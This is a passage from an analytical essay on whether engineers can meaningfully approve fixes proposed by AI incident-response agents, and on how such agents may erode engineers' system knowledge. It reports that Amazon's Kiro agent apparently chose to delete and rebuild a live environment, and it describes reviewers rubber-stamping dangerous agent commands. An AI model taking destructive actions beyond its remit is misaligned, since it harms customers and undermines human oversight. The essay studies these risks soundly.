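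Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. The Decoder reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and quotes Amazon calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

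The accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved and does not say whether Kiro deleted the environment. If it did, excessive permissions would have made the deletion possible, but the agent would still have had to choose it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done equal damage. But deleting and rebuilding is often sensible only in a test environment, where nobody depends on the system, and an engineer who knew that customers were using it would be less likely to choose that fix.

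If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro failed to do what AWS's engineers had done well two months earlier, when they took care not to make the EC2 failure worse. The Kiro team's own incident agent has read-only access, so it could not have deleted an environment. For engineers with write access, Amazon has introduced mandatory peer review for production access. A second person can now catch excessive permissions, but the review will stop a bad fix only if that person also sees what the agent plans to do and understands the system well enough to object.

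## Can an engineer judge a fix that an agent has worked out?

Suppose an agent finds that a service's servers are overloaded, concludes that it lacks capacity, and asks the engineer on call to approve more servers. The real fault is a broken cache, as in the incident that Claude misdiagnosed at Anthropic. Before approving, the engineer could ask whether adding servers might do damage, whether the evidence supports a shortage, and whether anything else would produce the same evidence. Adding servers is probably harmless here, and the servers really are overloaded, so only the third question would lead the engineer to the cache.

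Software can help with some of these questions much more than with others.

| Question | What software can check | What an engineer may need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action safe? | Spare capacity, conflicting actions, whether the action can be undone | Dangers that nobody has written a rule for |
| Is the diagnosis right? | Whether the agent collected the expected kinds of evidence | Whether that evidence shows a cause or a consequence |
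| Could something else explain the evidence? | Alternatives that are already on a list | What else the system contains, and which parts the agent cannot see |

Safety is the easiest part of the judgement to leave to software. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026), published by Google Cloud, describes a simulated incident in which an agent proposes a restart. A policy layer can forbid global restarts at peak traffic or require approval from two people. The engineer confirms the command only after these checks, when the software should have ruled out most of the foreseen dangers.

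Software can also check part of a diagnosis. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) presents a read-only agent for Kubernetes systems that cannot submit a report until it has gathered a minimum set of evidence. For example, if a program keeps crashing, the agent must look at the program's state and logs. But meeting this requirement does not show that the agent understood the logs. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that named the right cause in all five runs of one network fault but cited the wrong evidence each time. An engineer who followed its citations would have examined the wrong part of the system and might have rejected a correct diagnosis.

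Other explanations are the hardest to check because the evidence for them may be missing. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because it could not download its program image. A clean-up policy in Amazon's image store had deleted the image. ARGUS had no access to Amazon's systems, and its summary did not make that obvious. An engineer who knew about the policy could still have thought of it.

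### Who notices a bad fix?

Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test system, and ARGUS identified the right root cause each time, although two of its diagnoses left out details. The fixes it proposed were weaker. Two raters scored the summaries, and a practising on-call engineer settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered four scores where both raters had given full marks. One fix was to check the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although none of the evidence concerned Vault. Another was to search Amazon's image store for an image that came from a different company's store. Both fixes had looked sound to the raters. This was a small test at one company, but it suggests that people with operational experience notice mistakes that a careful reader misses.

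The study also includes interviews with six on-call engineers, who read some of these summaries. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis and questioned the recommended fixes. "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it," one said. Their doubts were reasonable given the scores. But fully trusting a diagnosis is risky, because the safety checks that can stop some bad fixes do nothing about a wrong explanation.

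The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes problems. It therefore saved the most time on the system they knew least, where its mistakes would also be hardest for them to spot.

A confidence label does not solve this. ARGUS calculates its label from the share of its queries that succeeded and the number of other sources it found, such as runbooks. A "Very High" label means the data collection went well, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. Two engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction".

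### The nursing experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Researchers on incident diagnosis recognised this danger early. *PACE-LM* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4's proposed cause would have led engineers further from the fix, and says such errors are hard to spot. The strongest experiment on how people handle wrong advice comes from nursing.

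Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran the study at Ohio State University. Woods's group also took part in the STELLA workshop. The three published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives the paper's title as "Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings". The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates, with varying amounts of clinical training.

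Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. They worked under four conditions:

- without AI help
- with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
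- with both the prediction and the annotations

Good performance meant high concern for the patients who had emergencies and low concern for the others. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies on their own, so a fall of 100% would mean they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they tended to rate them the wrong way round.

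The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, but the nurses misjudged these too when they came with a misleading prediction. The usual argument for human review is that people will catch what the machine misses, and these were cases where the nurses should have been able to do so.

Explanations gave little protection against wrong predictions. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect on judgement, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. Participants followed a wrong prediction even when the annotated data did not support it. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the researchers don't attribute this to laziness. Telling reviewers to try harder would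 therefore probably help little.

The study doesn't show how large the effect would be in incident response. Most participants were students, and they judged cases with a fixed set of information, whereas an engineer can run another query or call a colleague. The algorithm gave them only a percentage, while an incident agent gives a written argument with links to its data. The separate analysis of cases where the AI was most misleading also doesn't show how common such cases are.

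The effect probably runs in the same direction in incident response. A wrong conclusion misled people who had the evidence and could have judged the case correctly alone. An engineer who joins after the agent has investigated may be in a weaker position, because the agent has also chosen which evidence to show. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in health care, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Approving a fix that the agent has already worked out is closer to a handover than to considering both assessments together.

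It is less clear whether senior engineers would be better at resisting bad advice. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses assessing wounds, in which incorrect recommendations were less likely to sway those with more work experience. Correct recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold in that study, so ignoring them would also have been a mistake.

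### When good advice makes the next decision harder

The nurses did badly because the advice was wrong, but an experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues found that advice had a drawback even when it was right. They recruited about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles. Each played full games under three conditions. In some games, a chess program revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only warned the player that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

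Showing players the best move improved their immediate move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Warnings improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better overall than none. Poulidis and colleagues suggest that direct advice reduced the players' effort and left them less prepared for the next position.

A large outage also requires a series of decisions. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers still faced a stalled queue of leases after the DNS records were repaired. If an agent had supplied the DNS repair and an engineer had simply approved it, that engineer might have understood the first problem less well when starting on the second.

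However, chess players see the whole board, and the rules stay the same during the game. The experiment also measured only what happened within a game, so it is not evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

Poulidis and colleagues found that warnings alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players gained less from them. An experienced SRE may therefore need only a message that memory use began to climb when the latest release went out, while a newer colleague may need the agent to propose rolling it back. Poulidis and colleagues also favour direct advice when speed matters more than reflection, as it does in the first minutes of many outages.

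An engineer who has to approve an agent's fixes can reject too many of them as well as too few. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, another study of chess players, found that the players ignored too much high-quality advice, and that weaker players lost more by sticking to their first idea.

### Twelve wrong fixes a month

An illustrative calculation shows how these mistakes trade off. Suppose an agent proposes 200 fixes a month and 94% of them are right, the accuracy AWS claimed for its agent's diagnoses during the preview. That gives 188 good fixes and 12 wrong ones. Suppose also that stricter reviewers reject more good fixes, and that each such rejection prolongs an incident by 20 minutes. The rejection rates below are also assumptions.

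| Share of wrong fixes caught | Wrong fixes that reach the live system | Share of good fixes rejected | Good fixes rejected | Added delay per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 10% | 18.8 | 6.3 hours |
| 50% | 6 | 5% | 9.4 | 3.1 hours |
| 10% | 10.8 | 1% | 1.9 | 38 minutes |

The second column is 12 multiplied by the share of wrong fixes that reviewers miss. Tajima uses the same reasoning in a simulation of nurses' decisions, multiplying the chance that a person follows the machine by the chance that the machine is wrong to get the error rate. This calculation assumes people are always right when they overrule the machine. The table also counts errors people make on their own by including the good fixes they reject.

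Reviewers who catch 90% of wrong fixes instead of 50% stop about five more a month. Under these assumptions, they also add about three hours of delay, or 39 minutes for each extra wrong fix they stop. The delay is worthwhile if users usually lose more than 39 minutes to a wrong fix.

But careful review also delays the good fixes that engineers approve. If it takes four minutes longer than a quick look, the 188 good fixes wait another 12.5 hours in total. This raises the time lost to more than three hours for each extra wrong fix stopped. Losing that much time is easy to justify when a fix might delete a database, but not when it is a minor action that engineers can easily undo.

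An agent's wrong fixes are probably concentrated in unfamiliar incidents, where reviewers know least about what they are judging. A team could catch nearly every bad fix in routine incidents and still approve most of the bad fixes in rare ones.

Reviewers would also get little practice at catching mistakes. In a rotation of eight engineers, each would see about 25 proposals a month, and one or two would be wrong. An engineer who approved every proposal would nearly always be right, and would have little reason to stop.

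### What is known about real approvals

No company appears to have published how often its on-call engineers approve an agent's fixes, how long they spend on each decision, or how often somebody later reverses an approved action. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of survey respondents rely on people to check agents' outputs. In one of its case studies, an SRE agent recommends actions and engineers carry them out. Neither finding shows how many mistakes human review catches.

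The closest figures concern coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests out of habit. That may well be true, but an approval rate alone cannot show it. If 94% of an agent's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 94% of them, and so does a reviewer who rejects 6% at random.

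Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had run.

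If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the wrong fixes in the calculation above, more than ten of the 12 would reach the live system. Real reviewers of incident fixes might do much better, because the testers worked in an artificial environment, had nothing of their own at stake, and faced a long series of small requests. An engineer who receives one proposal during an outage has more reason to read it. But a plausible, wrong diagnosis is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

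How closely people review an agent's work seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind about what to build, but they still show that people engage with a plan. Engineers might therefore review an incident agent's work better if it asked them once to approve the diagnosis and planned steps together, and software checked the safety of each command.

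These figures come from a vendor's announcement that the automatic check would become the default. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The check looks for destructive or irreversible actions and actions outside the user's environment, so there is no obvious reason it would block an agent from adding servers to a service whose real problem was a broken cache.

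Companies could measure their own reviewers in a similar way. They could mix a few wrong proposals with real ones, block the wrong ones from running, and count how many of the wrong ones the engineers reject. These would need to include safe actions based on wrong diagnoses, because software is already good at catching dangerous commands.

### Approval as a temporary stage

Some engineers reply that approval was always meant to be temporary. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) describes a final stage of cloud operations in which agents act without approval for each action, while people set policies and audit the results. Safety at that stage depends on automatic rollback and on limits to what an agent may do and how much of the system it can affect. Malik's *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a similar design for network operations that gives agents more autonomy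 in steps and checks the outcome of each fix. Google also expects approval of routine fixes to be short-lived.

Some arrangements fall between approving everything and approving nothing. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run freely until they encounter a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then ask a person. Other agents act first and submit the result for review.

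There is a strong case for using automatic checks to stop destructive commands. Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that a good automatic check missed, so adding their approval to the check would have achieved little.

A wrong diagnosis is a harder test of an engineer's judgement when it leads to a harmless but useless action, such as draining traffic from the wrong location, because that action can pass every safety check. Even a sensible-looking action can fail, as the restart does in Carlesso's simulated incident after the engineer authorises it.

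When a failure is obvious, letting the agent try a fix may still be better than careful review. Suppose all 12 wrong fixes in the calculation were harmless, and the agent recognised each failure within ten minutes. They would waste at most two hours a month, far less than the time that careful review of every proposal would add, so users would be better off if the agent tried each fix and checked the service.

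That argument depends on the agent recognising the failure. If a server leaks memory and a restart stops the alarm, the agent may miss the leak. An engineer who knows that the leak began with a particular release could object, but only by questioning the agent's diagnosis as well as whether the restart is safe.

Useless actions can also do harm in a large outage. A restart may erase memory contents that would have revealed the fault. Each failed attempt takes time before an engineer joins, and several attempts can leave the system in a state that nobody fully understands. Limiting the number of attempts or calling an engineer as soon as the first fix fails would reduce this problem.

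Zhao and colleagues sensibly propose that agents be given more authority only when tests at the same level of authority show that services recover and that the side effects are acceptable. An agent that does no damage but often fails to fix the fault would not qualify. To apply this condition, a company would have to check whether the alarm stopped and whether the fault returned over the following days.

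Engineers could also review a sample of completed fixes the next morning, when no users are waiting. They could look at the raw telemetry before reading the agent's explanation, which would make their review more independent than an approval in the middle of the night. For routine, reversible fixes, this would probably catch more wrong diagnoses than asking for approval each time. In a novel outage, somebody has to judge an irreversible action before it runs. Automatic checks cannot supply an explanation that nobody has thought of.

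## Do engineers lose system knowledge when agents handle routine incidents?

Engineers question an agent's diagnosis using knowledge they gained mostly by investigating incidents themselves. When an agent handles the routine incidents, they get less of that experience. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. When designers regarded the operator as unreliable, they automated as much as they could. This left the operator to do "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", watch the automatic controls, and take over when they failed.

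Watching a process does not give operators the skills they need to take it over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. These physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Bainbridge thought that operators could also lose their knowledge of the plant, because people recall most easily what they use often, and because they develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the result. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation does.

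J. Paul Reed's *The Ironies of AI²*, a talk at the SREcon conference in March 2026, applied these ironies to people who run software, especially during incidents. Reed manages incident operations at Chime, a financial technology company. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports on a discussion that drew on his work and included speakers from Chime. The discussion covered the "Leftover Principle", which holds that as automation takes over routine tasks, people are left with the unusual and ambiguous ones. It also covered the risk that engineers will remain responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make confidently. Uptime Labs, which publicised the discussion, builds tools for practising incident response and so has an interest in the conclusion.

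Great Circle gives an example that doesn't involve AI. An auto-scaler, which adds servers as traffic grows, works so well that engineers stop thinking about scaling. One day it starts so many front-end servers that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new servers time out before they are ready, the auto-scaler tries again, and the cycle repeats. The engineers who respond need to understand behaviour they haven't dealt with daily since the auto-scaler took over.

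Engineers could lack the knowledge they need for four reasons. They may get too little practice, or remember a system that has since changed. Newcomers may never learn the system. And an engineer who knows it well may join an incident late, without knowing what has happened so far.

No published study appears to have measured on-call engineers' skills before and after their company adopted incident agents. The closest evidence is about programmers, doctors and pilots, and it is mixed.

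### One incident every two months

Suppose eight engineers share 40 incidents a month, so each handles five. If an agent closes 90% of them, four remain, and each engineer handles one every two months. The table shows how much less practice each engineer gets as the agent's share grows.

| Share the agent closes | Incidents left per month | Each engineer handles | Engineers, out of eight, who handle none in three months |
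|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | Five a month | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | Five every two months | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | One a month | 0.4 |
| 90% | 4 | One every two months | 1.8 |
| 95% | 2 | One every four months | 3.8 |

The last column is an average that assumes incidents arrive at random and are equally likely to reach any of the eight engineers. At 90%, an engineer can expect 1.5 incidents in three months and has a 22% chance, or e^(−1.5), of getting none. So in a typical quarter, about two of the eight would handle no incidents.

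If the agent closes the easiest incidents, the four that remain are the hardest. Each engineer was already handling one of these every two months before the agent arrived, so the agent has removed only routine incidents from their work. How much this matters depends on how well routine incidents prepare an engineer for hard ones.

Great Circle argues that ordinary operational work teaches engineers what a healthy system looks like, which helps them recognise an unhealthy one. But Google's training chapter warns that people learn little by reacting to one ticket after another. Both may be right, since an engineer probably learns a good deal from handling the first full disk on an unfamiliar service but very little from handling the twentieth.

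The variety of incidents engineers handle may matter more for keeping their system knowledge than the number. Suppose a team looks after ten services that fail equally often, and each engineer handles an incident on any given service about once every two months. If an agent takes over 90% of the incidents on each service, that interval grows to 20 months, and much of the service may have changed by then.

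The calculation also assumes a constant number of incidents. InfoQ points out that this number depends on how many changes a company makes and how likely each one is to cause a failure, and AI coding tools could substantially increase the number of changes. If incidents tripled to 120 a month and the agent still closed 90%, each engineer would handle three every two months. Engineers would get three times as much practice as in the first case, but users would experience many more failures.

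### What pilots kept and what they lost

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, graded the flying, and asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

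The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot how to steer. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. All 16 had trained in an older method of navigating by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Their more serious mistakes came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

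The pilots were also better at noticing a fault than at dealing with it. When the researchers made an altimeter lag behind the true altitude, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Only 11 checked it against another instrument, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Much of an SRE's work in an outage is more like this task than like steering the plane, because alarms already show that something is wrong and the engineer must decide which signals to trust.

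Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so their results show which skills were weak but not how far each had declined. In a 1971 experiment that they cite, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their physical skill but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking progress and recognising abnormal situations. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an engineer whose agent handles most incidents still works with the system in other ways.

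### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It concerns software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, when they worked without the software.

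The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced AI software and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups of procedures. But the procedures were not randomly assigned, so a change in the kind of patient, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

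A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used similar software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures at the start and 27.2% at the end, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their rate at the end did not differ significantly from their rate at the start. Three of these seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

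Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies got different results because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and any lost skill may have returned as they got used to working without it again.

Much like the Polish doctors, an SRE in a novel outage suddenly has to manage without AI help, even though the agent still handles other incidents. The comparison may understate the effect on engineers, because the doctors still performed every procedure themselves, while an agent can take over a whole investigation. But spotting a polyp depends on visual attention, which a screen that marks polyps could change within weeks. Knowledge of how a database and a cache depend on each other may last longer. The Polish figures show that experienced people may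 do worse without help within months, but we can't use them to estimate how much worse engineers would do.

### Remembering a system that has changed

Engineers' knowledge of a system can go out of date even if they forget nothing. Great Circle describes a hypothetical engineer who knew the deployment pipeline well six months ago from building, tuning and repairing it. AI tools have done most of that work since. The engineer now gets more done, but their understanding of the pipeline may be six months out of date, and they could miss an oddity that would be obvious to someone who worked on it last week.

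The STELLA report noted that engineers' mental models go out of date when colleagues change the system. This problem barely arises in the studies of pilots and doctors, because a 747's controls and a patient's colon change far less from month to month than a cloud service does. AI coding tools have probably made changes to cloud services more frequent, and incident response agents can add their own. If an agent moves traffic or edits a setting at night and the alarm clears, the engineer may have no reason to learn that anything is different.

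Routine incidents used to correct some of the mistaken beliefs engineers had about a system. An engineer who expected a restart to take ten seconds and saw it take two minutes learned that something had changed. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) notes that on-call rotations spread such knowledge through a team, and cites research in which gaps in operational knowledge were a leading cause of delayed mitigation. A team that hands its routine incidents to an agent loses many of these corrections, and its engineers may remain confident in beliefs about the system that are no longer true.

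### Newcomers who never learn the system

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once controlled the process by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience. A company might therefore see no problem in its first years with an incident agent, because its engineers learned the system before they started using the agent.

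In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth calls the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". She describes a PagerDuty scheme in which automation handles known issues, AI makes recommendations on partly understood ones, and people lead the response to novel failures. She reasonably asks where junior engineers would develop the judgement to lead that response, but she presents no data on SREs.

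An agent can also hide an engineer's lack of system knowledge. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that people may lose the ability to oversee a task when agents let them work outside their expertise. A developer could be on call for an unfamiliar service for months and seem to be doing the job well because the agent resolves every incident.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the strongest experimental evidence on learning. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had only the instructions and examples. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

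The programmers with AI scored significantly lower on the quiz. In Anthropic's summary, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the average without AI may have been nearer 65%. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shen was in an Anthropic fellowship programme and Tamkin works at the company, which sells AI for coding and so had no obvious interest in finding this result.

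The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to incident response. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. A senior SRE who relies on AI after joining a new team could therefore fail to learn its systems, just as a new graduate could.

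What the programmers asked the assistant to do seems to have mattered a great deal.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
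| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are small, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who wanted to understand the library may have both asked more questions and studied the code harder. Still, the programmers who handed over the debugging scored lowest, and debugging is much of what an SRE hands to an incident agent.

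The trial lasted about an hour and covered one small library. It does not show how much the programmers would have known after using the library at work for six months. They were told to finish as fast as possible, which probably discouraged some of them from stopping to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents that users don't need to question as often, but they did not test one.

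By contrast, a retrospective study of six endoscopists by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that those who had trained with AI later did better in their independent work than those who had trained without it. With so few people, the AI-trained group may simply have included the more able doctors. But the result is plausible, because software that marks a polyp shows the trainee what to look for next time. When an incident agent closes an alert overnight, though, a trainee engineer can learn from it only by going back and reading its investigation.

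### Joining late

An engineer with thorough, current knowledge of a system can still be unprepared for an incident in progress. Bainbridge noted that operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they predicted what the process would do and decided how to respond, for example by working out which reading was about to rise and what they would do about it. An operator who suddenly has to take over hasn't made these predictions and decisions, and must act on very little information.

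Even the shortest of those warm-ups would use up three months' allowance of downtime for a service with a 99.99% availability target. Incident agents are supposed to make such a warm-up unnecessary. *AI for SRE*, from Traversal, which sells such an agent, describes an engineer who starts with a finished summary of the damage, the likely causes and the most similar past incident. In its account, the engineer validates the diagnosis from the first minute instead of spending the first five to ten minutes collecting these facts.

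For an engineer who has just woken up, the agent's summary is probably a better start than a bare alarm. But if the agent has worked for half an hour and failed, an engineer who had spent that time investigating would have seen which graphs moved first and which results were surprising, and might have noticed something nobody had asked about. The summary may leave out these details, and the engineer may also have to separate the effects of the agent's attempted fixes from the original fault.

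Unlike the other kinds of loss, this one can disappear during the incident as the engineer examines the system and catches up, but the delay prolongs the incident for users.

### Could agents teach engineers instead?

Agents can show engineers parts of a system that they would never have explored alone. For example, an engineer who read the Kiro agent's investigation of the uneven quotas would have learned about a bug that might never have come up in a routine incident.

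*Log-Insight* (2026) provides some evidence that engineers use an agent's work this way. The tool diagnoses incidents from logs and lists its evidence in each report, for example how often a particular server's address appears in the logs of failed and successful requests. Engineers can check these figures in the database before they act. They reported using the figures to "build intuition about the incident" and to choose what to investigate next, even when they already trusted the conclusion. This was informal feedback from one operations team, and nobody tested what the engineers remembered later.

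In the programming trial, participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored 65%, and those who asked for explanations along with the code scored 68%, about the same as the group without AI. Only the two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions did clearly better. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that people can use AI without learning less, but hardly any reason to think that they learn more.

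The playbooks, postmortems and lessons that agents write can also preserve knowledge that used to exist only in someone's head. Malesevic and Heiser write that agents at Google can use the risk categories that AI Insights attaches to incidents, and that SREs can use them to find the areas that most need attention. Written knowledge remains when an experienced engineer leaves, and a newcomer can search it. But a stored lesson helps in a novel outage only if an engineer or agent recognizes that it applies. The engineer may not have read it, and the agent may be down.

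The time this frees could matter more than either. In the earlier example, the agent closes 36 incidents a month. If each would have taken an hour, every engineer on the team gains four and a half hours a month. Spending a few of those hours tracing how requests move through the system might well teach engineers more than the routine incidents did.

There is little sign so far that agents are freeing much of SREs' time. *The SRE Report 2026*, a survey by the vendor Catchpoint, found that the median share of work respondents described as toil (repetitive operational work) had risen from 20% to 34% in a year. The survey can't show that AI caused the rise, and respondents may disagree about what counts as toil. But if agents were already freeing large amounts of time across the profession, toil would more likely have fallen.

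People may also spend the time that automation frees on something else. In the simulator, pilots thought about unrelated matters 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on and 5% when it was off, even though one purpose of cockpit automation is to let them concentrate on following the flight. Those whose minds wandered most also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow the automation keep their skills, although the data show only a correlation.

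Vendors may not be designing agents to help engineers learn. Great Circle cites the engineer Fred Hebert's observation that companies market coding assistants as partners, with the developer in control, but market operations tools as a way to make the work go away.

### Lost skill or different skill?

Some loss of knowledge or skill is harmless, such as forgetting the quirks of a retired release tool. Malesevic and Heiser argue that trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive", and that SREs should move from being operators to being architects. In Google's podcast *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko describes a similar change that Google's SREs have already been through, a five-year effort to replace many separate systems for releases, monitoring, capacity and incident response with common platforms.

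A skill still matters if engineers need it when the agent cannot resolve an outage. Most of the time, they probably don't need to remember the exact syntax of a log query, since other software can write it unless that software is down too. But they clearly need to be able to predict what will happen to the other locations when one of them loses its traffic. Architects need this ability as much as operators do, because someone has to decide which actions an agent may take and when. Google's proposed change could therefore make some manual skills obsolete, but it would still depend on system knowledge.

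Ordinary incident statistics will not show whether engineers are losing system knowledge. Suppose a team handles 40 incidents a month, of which 36 take half an hour each and four take four hours each. The average is 51 minutes. If an agent takes over the 36 short incidents, the average for those that people handle rises to four hours, even if the engineers are as good as before.

A fair test would have engineers work on faults in a copy of the system before the agent is introduced and again a year later, and compare their results with those of a team that had no agent. The faults would have to be new to the engineers and similar in difficulty both times. Before investigating, the engineers would predict what would happen if particular components slowed down or failed. They would then diagnose the fault from raw telemetry. In some trials, they would join half an hour into the incident, with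 a summary from an agent that had failed to find the cause. The results should distinguish between different kinds of decline.

| Result after a year | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Slower at writing queries, but just as good at predicting failures and choosing mitigations | A change in which skills matter |
| Worse at predicting and diagnosing, even in parts of the system that have not changed | Too little practice |
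| Wrong mainly about parts that have changed during the year | Out-of-date knowledge |
| Experienced engineers do as well as before, but new hires do worse than earlier new hires did | Newcomers not learning the system |
| Good results from the start of an incident, but poor ones after joining late | Missing context |

Real results would overlap, since an engineer can be both out of practice and out of date. A company that already uses an agent can no longer test its engineers before introducing it. It could still compare them with a team that has not adopted one, but companies tend to introduce agents first where incidents are most routine, so the two teams may have differed from the start.

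## Should engineers keep practising manual incident response, and how?

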